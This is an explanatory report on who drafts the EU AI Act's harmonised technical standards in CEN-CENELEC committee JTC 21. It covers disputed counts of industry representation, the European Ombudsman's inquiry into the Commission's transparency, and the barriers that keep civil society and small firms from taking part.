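# Who writes the AI Act's technical standards: stakeholder representation and industry influence under request M/593

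## How the AI Act's standards are written and who may take part

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software or AI in medical devices. Two private organisations are writing the technical standards that will set out those duties in detail: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, argues that a few large technology companies dominate the drafting committee and that the public cannot find out whom its members work for. The European Commission, which requested the standards, replies that participation is broad and that it reviews every standard before it takes legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *How the European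 Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more open.

### What a harmonised standard does

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission traced the AI Act's use of standards to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which legislators write only "essential requirements" into a product law and standards bodies work out the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the Commission's request to support such a law. Companies don't have to follow it, but they usually do because it can give them a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements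 the standard covers.

A company that sells software for screening CVs has to satisfy Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, because Annex III lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. These articles cover matters from risk management and data to human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 10, the company's training data must be sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The company has to decide whether to measure that against the whole population or against the people who usually apply for the job, and how far the tool's error rates for men and women may diverge. The Act gives no figure, but a standard on data quality could supply a method, if not a number. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wrote in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that it expected standards to specify the main techniques for establishing that data are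 representative, correct and complete.

If the company follows such a standard, and the Commission has published its reference, a national inspector has to start from the presumption that the data meet Article 10. The company may ignore the standard, but it must then show that its own method is good enough. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Every harmonised standard for the Act must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the Act's articles, and where the annex shows a gap, the company must show compliance without the presumption.

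The standard matters more for a CV-screening tool because no outside body has to inspect the tool before it goes on sale. Recital 43 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that among the Annex III uses only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. The company assesses its own CV-screening tool, and a harmonised standard is the obvious benchmark.

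### From the request to the Official Journal

Only the Commission can start the process. It prepares a standardisation request, consults the standards bodies and certain EU-funded stakeholder organisations, and puts the text to a committee of member states for an opinion. CEN and CENELEC may then accept or refuse. The Commission adopted its AI request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. It listed ten subjects:

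- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

After the Act's text was final, the Commission repealed M/593 and replaced it with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers the same ten subjects and sets a later deadline. Catalogues such as iTeh's *M/613* list the new request under the number M/613, as an amendment to M/593.

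JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for drafting the standards. Danish Standards runs its secretariat, according to the title page of one of the committee's drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). The committee's working groups write the text. To join one, a person must be appointed by a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, and can then propose wording and argue for it in meetings. The EU-funded stakeholder organisations also send representatives. Seven Commission officials are "European Counsellors", who may attend and speak, chiefly to explain the Act, but may not vote. The Commission says they do not take part in drafting. Working groups seek consensus, which in standardisation means that nobody maintains a serious objection to an important point, so influence at this stage goes to people who attend regularly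 and bring proposed text.

When the committee has a finished draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone may comment, including people outside JTC 21, but comments go through the national bodies, which also vote on the draft then. DIN (2026), for example, published the draft standard on quality management in German and English on 20 February 2026 and accepted comments until 20 April.

The formal vote comes next. Only the national bodies can vote, not individual experts, companies, campaign groups or the Commission. A company can still try to influence the outcome through the national committee that prepares its country's position. In October 2025, with the AI standards badly late, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up this process.

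The Commission then assesses each approved standard. Its AI Office, which supervises the Act, does this with help from the Joint Research Centre. Officials use a checklist that they share with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard must, for instance, be coherent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025 about a dozen officials used it to review all the drafts that then existed, and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission has also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within organisations, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. The Joint Research Centre had similarly pointed out in 2024 that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas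 the Act is meant to protect the individuals whom the AI affects.

The review can therefore have consequences. But the European Commission says it can only endorse a standard or decline to, and that it may not interfere with the technical content of a draft that satisfies the Act and the request. If there were two lawful ways to test a CV-screening tool for bias, one cheap and one thorough, then by the Commission's account JTC 21 and the national bodies would choose between them.

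If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. A member state or the European Parliament can later lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Where standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

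### The rules on participation

Both requests contain clauses on who should take part. According to the Joint Research Centre, M/593 explicitly called for measures to involve participants other than large industry players, such as small firms and civil society. CEN and CENELEC had to report their progress to the Commission every six months. The 2025 decision shortened the interval to three months, although the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman still gives six. Each report must describe how the two bodies have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation of the relevant stakeholders", and how they have kept the standards in line with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection. For the latter, they "shall gather relevant expertise in those areas". They must also give appropriate consideration to the costs of small and medium-sized firms. A recital describes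 the participation of public authorities at every stage as important.

These clauses mostly require a description of the efforts made. The 2025 decision reserves no seats for small firms or civil society and does not cap industry's share. It does not define who counts as an expert in fundamental rights or set a minimum number of them. A committee could comply with all these clauses and still consist largely of company employees.

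The general duty behind them comes from Article 5 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's basic law on standardisation. It requires the standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms and of consumer, environmental and social groups when the bodies take on new work and when they discuss and comment on drafts, but it does not give those groups a vote.

Regulation 2022/2480 amended that law in 2022 in response to a different concern, influence from outside the EU and EEA. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that the Commission had proposed to have national delegates from EU and EEA countries handle its requests, to avoid "undue influence" from actors elsewhere on standards in key areas such as cybersecurity. The Commission had already criticised ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, whose members include companies, for letting non-European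 players influence it. The Commission then addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC only, with ETSI in a consulting role.

As adopted, the amendment lets only the national standards bodies decide whether to accept a Commission request, which new projects to open under it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The change mattered more for ETSI than for CEN and CENELEC, where the national bodies already held the formal vote. The amendment does not cover drafting, so it offers little protection against foreign firms' influence over a standard's wording. A national body may still appoint an employee of an American company's European subsidiary to a working group, and that employee may write the text on which the national bodies later vote.

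### The four Annex III organisations

Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012 sets criteria for European organisations that can receive EU funding to represent interests with little presence in standardisation. Four organisations fill these roles: Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers. The Commission puts its average yearly grants at €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants have to cover their work on all standards, including those for toys and machinery as well as AI. All four follow JTC 21, and SBS convenes its working group on risk and quality management.

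These organisations can speak in working groups and comment on drafts. Since 1 January 2017, three of them, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC, have also had a right of Opinion. According to CEN-CENELEC, each may submit a formal statement on a draft or final draft standard, using a template in which it also describes its part in the work and lists the comments it has already made. The technical board above the committees receives a register of these Opinions at every meeting, and the organisations learn how theirs were followed up.

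An Opinion is not part of the ballot, however, and if the national bodies approve the standard despite it, the approval stands. It does let a consumer or trade union expert take an objection beyond the committee, which helps an organisation with few people on it.

### Why it matters in law who the authors are

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has treated harmonised standards as more than advice, so how they are written and who may take part matter beyond the industries concerned.

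In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it can interpret harmonised standards, although private bodies write them, because they form part of EU law. Ireland's Supreme Court had referred the question in a dispute between a contractor and the supplier of crushed stone for a Dublin youth centre, which cracked after the stone swelled. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. The Court relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring the work and publishing the reference. The Ombudsman has since told the Commission that the judgment gives it a duty of "detailed monitoring". The Commission accepted that responsibility but insisted that technical content is the standards bodies' responsibility.

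In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. CEN sells its standards through its national members, and the Commission refused the request in order to protect commercial interests. The Court of Justice overruled the Commission, reasoning that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read such standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission acknowledges in its 2025 request that people may ask for the finished AI standards on the same basis.

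The scope of the second ruling is debatable. The Commission holds that a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and agendas are not law and the ruling does not cover them. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not taken a position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. For now, a job applicant who suspects that a CV-screening tool has treated them unfairly could obtain the finished standard the vendor relies on in its defence, but would have no comparable right to learn who wrote it.

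### The position in December 2026

The Official Journal lists one standard from JTC 21, EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The other standards were still in development on 21 October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which was last updated that day. They have missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025. The Commission set the second only ten weeks in advance.

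Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation gives late standards as one of its reasons, so JTC 21's pace has helped delay the protection the Act gives people.

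The CV-screening company can now use a harmonised standard for quality management, but not yet for its data, human oversight or accuracy. If it puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the high-risk rules will not apply to that tool. The exception is such a tool meant for public authorities, for which the company has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first of the high-risk rules take effect.

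## Counts of who sits on the drafting committee, and the Ombudsman's inquiry

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Two attempts to measure industry's share of the committee reached opposite results. Outside campaigners counted members and found that most worked for companies or consultancies. A group inside the committee sent out a questionnaire, and the Commission says the answers show that most members come from elsewhere. The disagreement may be due to how seven consultants are classified.

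### A count from LinkedIn

The outside count appeared in January 2025 in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. The group had asked JTC 21's secretariat for a list of participants and got no answer, so its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They included anyone who mentioned the committee on their own profile, as well as people whom others clearly described in posts as taking part. Speaker profiles and similar pages yielded a few more names. The researchers ended up with 143 people and sorted them by the kind of organisation they represent:

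| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The headline figure of 55% combines the first two rows, which total 78 people. The article's text does not identify the 29 people in the last row, who could be civil servants, staff of standards bodies or employees of trade associations. At least two members also work for DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbies for the technology industry in Brussels.

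Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives come from American firms. That is about 13 of the 54 people in the first row, or 9% of the whole sample. It found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, and says that Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm also send people. Those firms add up to at least 14 people, slightly more than the reported share implies. It also found people who had recently left Microsoft or Google, and six former long-time IBM employees. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

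More than half of the company representatives were European. Most European firms had one person on the committee, and a few larger ones, such as Philips and the testing company DEKRA, had two, so the delegations from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei were unusually large. But even with Amazon and Google included, these firms accounted for only about 15 of the 143 people. The numbers support the claim that industry had a narrow majority, but not the claim that a few technology giants dominate the committee, which would need other evidence, such as who does the drafting.

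The researchers compiled the list from LinkedIn and could not confirm every person's membership, although several of their sources said it looked accurate. They saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants can use a seat on the committee that writes the AI Act's standards to advertise their expertise, whereas civil servants have little to gain from mentioning it. That would inflate the industry share. Large companies may also tell their staff to be discreet, which would reduce it.

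The list is also incomplete. The European Commission (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in a letter to the group on 8 January 2025. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people on the list, then 57 were missing from it. Companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of those 57 worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. They would have a majority if they employed at least 23 of the 57. That is 40%, well below their 55% share of the list, so a majority was likely but not certain.

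The Commission did not dispute it at the time. In the same letter, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that it had no official figures yet and that a task force on inclusiveness was working on them.

### The national committees

The evidence is firmer for some of the national committees that decide how their countries vote, because a few standards bodies publish the membership. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of these lists:

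- In France, industry makes up more than half of AFNOR's AI committee, which includes several people each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM. Academics and researchers account for 18%, and civil society for 4%.
- In the United Kingdom, whose standards body BSI still takes part in European standardisation, over half of the 89 members come from industry. About one in five is an academic, and two members come from civil society.
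- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. More branches of Philips sit on the committee than civil society organisations.

Civil society has a smaller share of the French and British committees (4% and 2%) than of the JTC 21 sample (9%). The difference matters because only the national bodies vote. Three countries are a small sample, though, and committees that publish their membership may differ from those that don't.

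### The committee's own questionnaire

On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's inclusiveness group, which the trade union confederation ETUC leads, launched a questionnaire on the nationality and gender of working group participants and the interests they represent. The European Commission summarised the results in one sentence of its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

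The Commission did not give the exact share, the number of people who answered or the definition of an independent. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which outsiders cannot access.

Uneven response rates could distort the results. Suppose a committee has 200 experts, half of them from industry. If 60 of the 100 experts from outside industry fill in the form, but only 40 of the 100 from industry do, the results will show a 60% majority from outside industry. Such a gap is plausible here because trade unionists and civil society organisations were active in the group that sent the questionnaire, and their colleagues may have been keener to answer it than a company engineer who attends for one standard. Without the response rates, people outside the committee cannot tell whether this happened.

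The result is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's acknowledgement of an industry majority in January, nine weeks before the questionnaire went out. The committee's membership may have changed, but probably not by much in that time. The January statement may have been only an impression. The Commission had a list of registered members at the time, but it later said that the list names only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer, so officials could not have worked out industry's share from it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission does not explain the change.

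### Seven consultants

Both majorities could describe much the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, which left 65 people on the other side. A self-employed consultant who filled in the questionnaire might well have ticked "independent". The result depends on how many did:

| Consultants who count as independent | Companies and remaining consultants | Everyone else |
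|---|---|---|
| None | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| 7 | 71 (just under 50%) | 72 (just over 50%) |
| All 24 | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

Some of the 24 were hardly independent, since Deloitte and Ernst & Young, two multinational consultancies, each had more than one person on the list. That still leaves up to 20 others, and only seven would have to be counted on the other side.

The table favours the Commission by counting all 29 people in the unexplained group as coming from outside industry. If some of them work for trade associations, more consultants would have to count as independent to produce a majority. If none of the 29 belonged to the Commission's four categories, even counting all 24 consultants as independent would bring the total to only 60 of 143.

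Both ways of classing consultants are defensible. A person who advises hospitals on medical software one month and an AI company the next does not speak for a single employer, but may depend on companies for income and may even attend meetings for a client. Corporate Europe Observatory says that participants in JTC 21 meetings learn only a speaker's name and country, and that consultants need not declare publicly whose interest they represent. Neither label is reliable unless consultants disclose their clients.

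The Commission's total also doesn't show how many committee members speak for the people AI systems affect, such as job applicants rejected by CV-screening software, which is what the Commission's critics want to know. The total combines civil society with academics, officials and independents, so the Commission's statement could be true even if civil society had 9% of the seats, as in the LinkedIn sample. The Ombudsman had asked for numbers in six separate categories, including one for consultancies, and the Commission replied with a single total for four.

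### What a headcount leaves out

Even a complete and accurate list of members would count someone who drafts half a standard the same as someone who only follows the correspondence. A headcount would record both the consumer organisation ANEC and the environmental organisation ECOS as civil society, although the Commission reports that ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS seems to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions.

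The same is true on the national committees. An officer on one of them told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, who employs those five matters more than who is on a list of fifty or a hundred. Large companies can pay someone to do this as a job, so their share of the hours is probably higher than their share of the names, but nobody has published figures on hours.

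In *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory found a listed editor, the person in charge of the text, for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was using as a basis for its own work. Six of the seven represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission later ruled out for quality management, and was also JTC 21's editor for that item. But large companies do not hold all the important posts, since the small-firm organisation SBS convenes one of the main working groups.

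Votes belong to countries. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require the head of a delegation to present the position its national committee has agreed, so leading three delegations does not give Microsoft three votes, although a head can do a lot to shape the delegation's position beforehand.

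### What members may disclose

The campaigners had to use LinkedIn because participants may say who they are but are wary of saying who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct as forbidding people to reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants. The full sentence, which the European Commission supplied to the Ombudsman, is narrower and covers people "when using information received but not included in official minutes without prior consent". That resembles a common rule for private meetings, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

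At least some participants think the rule covers more than that. A member of a non-profit told the campaigners that the confidentiality rules were so broad that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

Under a separate rule in CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents should not go to anyone outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a standard to their national standards body, because confidentiality requirements apply to all projects in progress.

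CEN and CENELEC point out that they have told the public more about this committee than they usually do. The committee has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024, its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of the standards in progress, which he described as "highly unusual" for a standards committee. These make the work easier to follow, but outsiders still can't read the minutes or look up a member's employer.

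### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. It also sent a paper in which an outside lawyer argued that the rule of law requires transparency and a right to participate in standardisation. On 16 July, before the Commission had answered the request for documents, the group complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, so the complaint was against the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC.

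The group wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on legislation and policy. According to the Commission's later summary of the complaint, this would mean publishing minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations. Consultants would have to declare their interests and name the clients they represent. The Commission would also have to improve the balance between industry and societal interests.

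On 28 August, the Commission refused the request for documents. It said that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly, and that it neither held nor had access to documents showing the experts' affiliations. The campaigners could have asked it to reconsider, but did not.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

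### The Commission's reply

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it held no official statistics on whom the members represented, and cited the questionnaire instead. It also defended industry's "central" role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the technology and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. This is a good reason to have many engineers from industry on the committee, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of their employers.

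The Commission's grounds for keeping the minutes from the public had changed by then. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission first told the campaigners that participants shared the minutes among themselves, but that data protection and copyright ruled out wider publication. In August 2025, it said that it did not receive the minutes directly. In February 2026, it argued that such documents are not law and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also acknowledged in this reply that five AI Office officials and a few colleagues elsewhere can open JTC 21's folders on the online platform, so officials may be able to read the minutes even if they do not receive them directly.

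The Commission objected to applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21 mainly because they require members to declare that they have no conflicts of interest. Under that requirement, companies that sell AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. The Commission is right about that requirement, but much of what the campaigners asked for would exclude nobody. An AI company's engineer could stay on the committee if the employer's name were public, and so could a consultant who had to name a client.

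The Commission responded to the proposal to publish the groups' membership and documents only by saying that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Free access to drafts might reduce the two organisations' sales, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of members' employers would.

### The decision of November 2026

In her letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and what it does to make participation more inclusive. She considered transparency unresolved and asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

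The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. In the summary of her decision, she credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with conducting a meaningful review of the standards before approving them. She also noted that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, led with that request.

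The Ombudsman did not accept the core of the complaint, that the Commission had failed in its duties, but she did share the campaigners' concern about secrecy. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle who has the majority on JTC 21.

The Commission could settle much of that question without new legislation. It could ask CEN and CENELEC to include in their regular progress reports the number of experts from each type of employer, with consultants counted separately. The Commission could then publish the figures without naming experts or releasing drafts.

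## Interviews and participants' accounts of the barriers to taking part

Corporate Europe Observatory found only 13 people from civil society among the 143 JTC 21 participants it could identify. People who have worked on standards say that eligibility rules exclude many civil society organisations, and that few of the others have the time to take part. The earliest of these accounts are in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published more than a year before the AI Act became law.

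### Seven interviews in 2022

The lead author, Christine Galvagna, interviewed seven people in spring 2022. Three represented consumers or workers: Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, Philippe Saint-Aubin, who worked on JTC 21 for ETUC, and Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress. The other four were standards experts. David Filip worked for Huawei's Irish research centre, Ansgar Koene for Ernst & Young and Adam Leon Smith for the technology firm Dragonfly. James Davenport was a professor at the University of Bath. Galvagna also held an online workshop for civil society groups outside standardisation. Fewer than half of its 25 participants answered the polls.

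Workshop participants mentioned time more often than any other barrier. Saint-Aubin estimated that working on a standard takes two to ten hours a month, with the most work when the group settles comments on its draft. A standard usually takes two to five years, and closer to five in a new field like AI. The civil society interviewees said they had to attend nearly every meeting to be credible. Some of ANEC's national counterparts lost their good standing under their standards body's rules after missing meetings, and the body then disregarded their contributions. Towers called the process "difficult to navigate" and the jargon "a real barrier".

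Many organisations can't join in their own name. To become a liaison organisation, which may attend and comment but not vote, a group needs representatives in at least four of the countries that belong to CEN and CENELEC. Fewer than a quarter of the groups polled met that condition. None had the mandate from organisations in at least two-thirds of member states that is required for EU funding as an Annex III organisation. The groups could still apply to a national standards body, but company representatives usually outnumber and outvote civil society there.

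Some of the problem lies with civil society itself. Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen organisations that work on AI policy how to reword vague requirements in the Act, and got no suggestions. Saint-Aubin thought that even with more money he would struggle to find trade unionists willing to do the work.

The technical experts mostly welcomed civil society, but for a limited purpose. Koene recalled that people without computing backgrounds had proposed useful annexes on cultural and legal differences for another organisation's bias standard. The experts did not want help deciding what the Act's vaguer terms mean, because they thought legislators should do that. Davenport gave the example of hiring software. No British or EU law specifies whether a shortlist should have equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among applicants, and he thought it unreasonable of policymakers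 to leave that choice to a standards committee.

Galvagna interviewed only seven people, and most of the experts approached declined. JTC 21 had only just begun its work, so the interviewees often drew on experience from other committees. Galvagna had taken part in ETUC's AI task force and had once applied, with a student-led non-profit, for liaison status and been turned down. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the study, and IBM has employees on JTC 21. But the estimates of hours and the eligibility rules are fairly concrete, and later accounts agree with them.

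### What became of the institute's proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed adding categories to Annex III of the standardisation regulation, for interests such as privacy or education, so that more organisations would have funding and a guaranteed place. This had not happened by February 2026, when the European Commission still listed the same four organisations.

The institute also wanted more civil society experts to receive grants from StandICT, an EU-funded scheme that pays individuals to work on standards. The scheme is still running but small. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with AI companies and other organisations, puts its funding at €2.925 million. The money covers many technical fields and nine calls for applications over two years, an average of €325,000 a call.

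The remaining proposal was a central hub to train newcomers and represent groups that cannot attend regularly. Parts of such a hub now exist. JTC 21's inclusiveness group, which the committee set up in January 2023 at the suggestion of SBS and ETUC, two months before the study, publishes a newsletter. ANEC trains consumer experts, and AFNOR is preparing EU-funded training materials for new committee members. ETUC gathers the views of national unions and takes them to the committee, and ANEC does much the same for consumer groups, but privacy organisations have no EU-funded equivalent.

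### Who takes part, and with what resources

Of the four Annex III organisations, SBS, ANEC and ETUC are active on JTC 21, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says that the working group SBS convenes also handles conformity assessment, and that ANEC now co-chairs the inclusiveness group with ETUC. ETUC also joins technical discussions in several working groups, although its average EU grant of €366,000 a year is the smallest of the four.

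Together, the four organisations receive about €4.2 million a year in grants for all their work on standards. The Commission says that EU funding mostly offsets their costs, but these are only the costs of the work they take on. In CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for technical committee officers, ETUC describes how it rations its work. It has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standardisation and 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. They cover face masks, hairdressers' gloves and wind turbines as well as AI. Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years.

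ETUC calls the system "pay to play". A company can recover the cost of an expert's time by selling products that meet the standard, but a trade union has no such products to sell. *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) makes the same argument. ECOS led the work on this paper for the High-Level Forum, which helps to set the EU's priorities for standards. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC supported the work, so they do not seem to dispute the problem.

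In December 2025, JTC 21's working group on engineering had eight documents in progress, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By Saint-Aubin's estimate of two to ten hours a month per document, following all eight would take roughly 16 to 80 hours a month, or two days to two full working weeks. JTC 21 has five working groups, so an organisation that wanted a say in all of them would probably need more than one full-time expert.

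ANEC has found extra money outside the EU budget. It reports in *Ongoing and past projects* that the Mercator Foundation paid for its AI standards work from 2022 to 2024. The European AI & Society Fund then financed a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, who met for training in Brussels in April 2025. Consumer representation therefore depends partly on private donors, who may change priorities before the standards are finished.

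The Commission also names three active participants from outside the Annex III group, which are 5Rights (a campaign for children's rights online), Equinet (the network of national equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit (a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms). In 2022, the Ada Lovelace interviewees could name only one liaison organisation on JTC 21, ForHumanity, which specialises in auditing AI. ForHumanity, 5Rights and Equinet attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, as did ANEC, ETUC and SBS. About 200 people had registered. Civil society has become more visible, but it is still a small part of the committee.

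The inclusiveness group was meant to measure whether being present gives participants influence. In CEN and CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, published in July 2024, the group defined inclusiveness as everyone with an interest participating effectively and having their views duly considered. It planned to propose indicators that working groups could use to check their own practice. According to ETUC, the group's 2025 survey asked participants how much time they commit and how well they know the Act and fundamental rights. The answers would be better evidence than one trade unionist's estimate, but they are on the platform that outsiders cannot access.

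Participation is even harder when a standard is drafted at the international bodies ISO and IEC, as JTC 21's logging standard is. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join there, and ECOS reports that some ISO and IEC committees have turned down requests to join from ECOS, ETUC and SBS. The three can still comment through the European committee, but they can't attend the ISO or IEC meetings where members decide what to do with the comments. The paper recommends that European national bodies vote for such requests and that member states fund civil society's work on national committees.

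### Small firms: joining and complying

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with between five and about 4,000 staff, including the AI company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Only "a small fraction" took an active part in standardisation. Most of the small and medium-sized providers said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly" because they lacked resources and knowledge of the process. Several interviewees said the process favoured larger corporations, and some called the discussions "one-sided". The interviews are good evidence that small firms rarely take part, but for that reason they are weaker evidence of what happens in the meetings.

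The interviewees also worried about the cost of complying with the Act and its standards. Some expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. Legal technology companies put their annual costs at €200,000 to €300,000. These figures don't include the cost of taking part in JTC 21. Even a perfectly balanced committee could write a standard that is expensive to comply with, and the interviews can't show that small firms would have obtained a cheaper one by taking part.

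The firms that gave these estimates would benefit from simpler standards and later deadlines, both of which the study recommends. Its authors also have interests. Kilian was on the board of the German AI Association and ran CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel also worked. Jäck worked for the General Catalyst Institute. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, names the institute and the association as the organisations behind the study.

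The paper also states that American technology and consulting companies often make up the majority on standards committees, but it gives no count to support this. American companies, together with consultancies of all nationalities, made up only about a quarter of the LinkedIn sample.

Small firms and civil society both lack time and money, but they don't necessarily want the same standards. More start-ups on JTC 21 would reduce the influence of large companies, but a start-up that sells CV-screening software has little reason to argue for a stricter bias test and may well argue for a cheaper one.

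### The decision to speed up

The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation given to member state delegates that September, attributes the delay in the standards to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus among different interests, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. At least the second of these results from including more people.

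The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted their exceptional measures at a meeting on 14–16 October. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to go straight to publication if the national bodies approve it at the public enquiry. The two measures change the procedure as follows:

| Stage | Usual procedure | Accelerated procedure |
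|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group writes the text | For six drafts, a small group finishes the text and the working group makes final comments |
| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment, and national bodies vote | No change |
| Comments from the enquiry | Can change the text before publication | Wait for the next version if the vote is positive |
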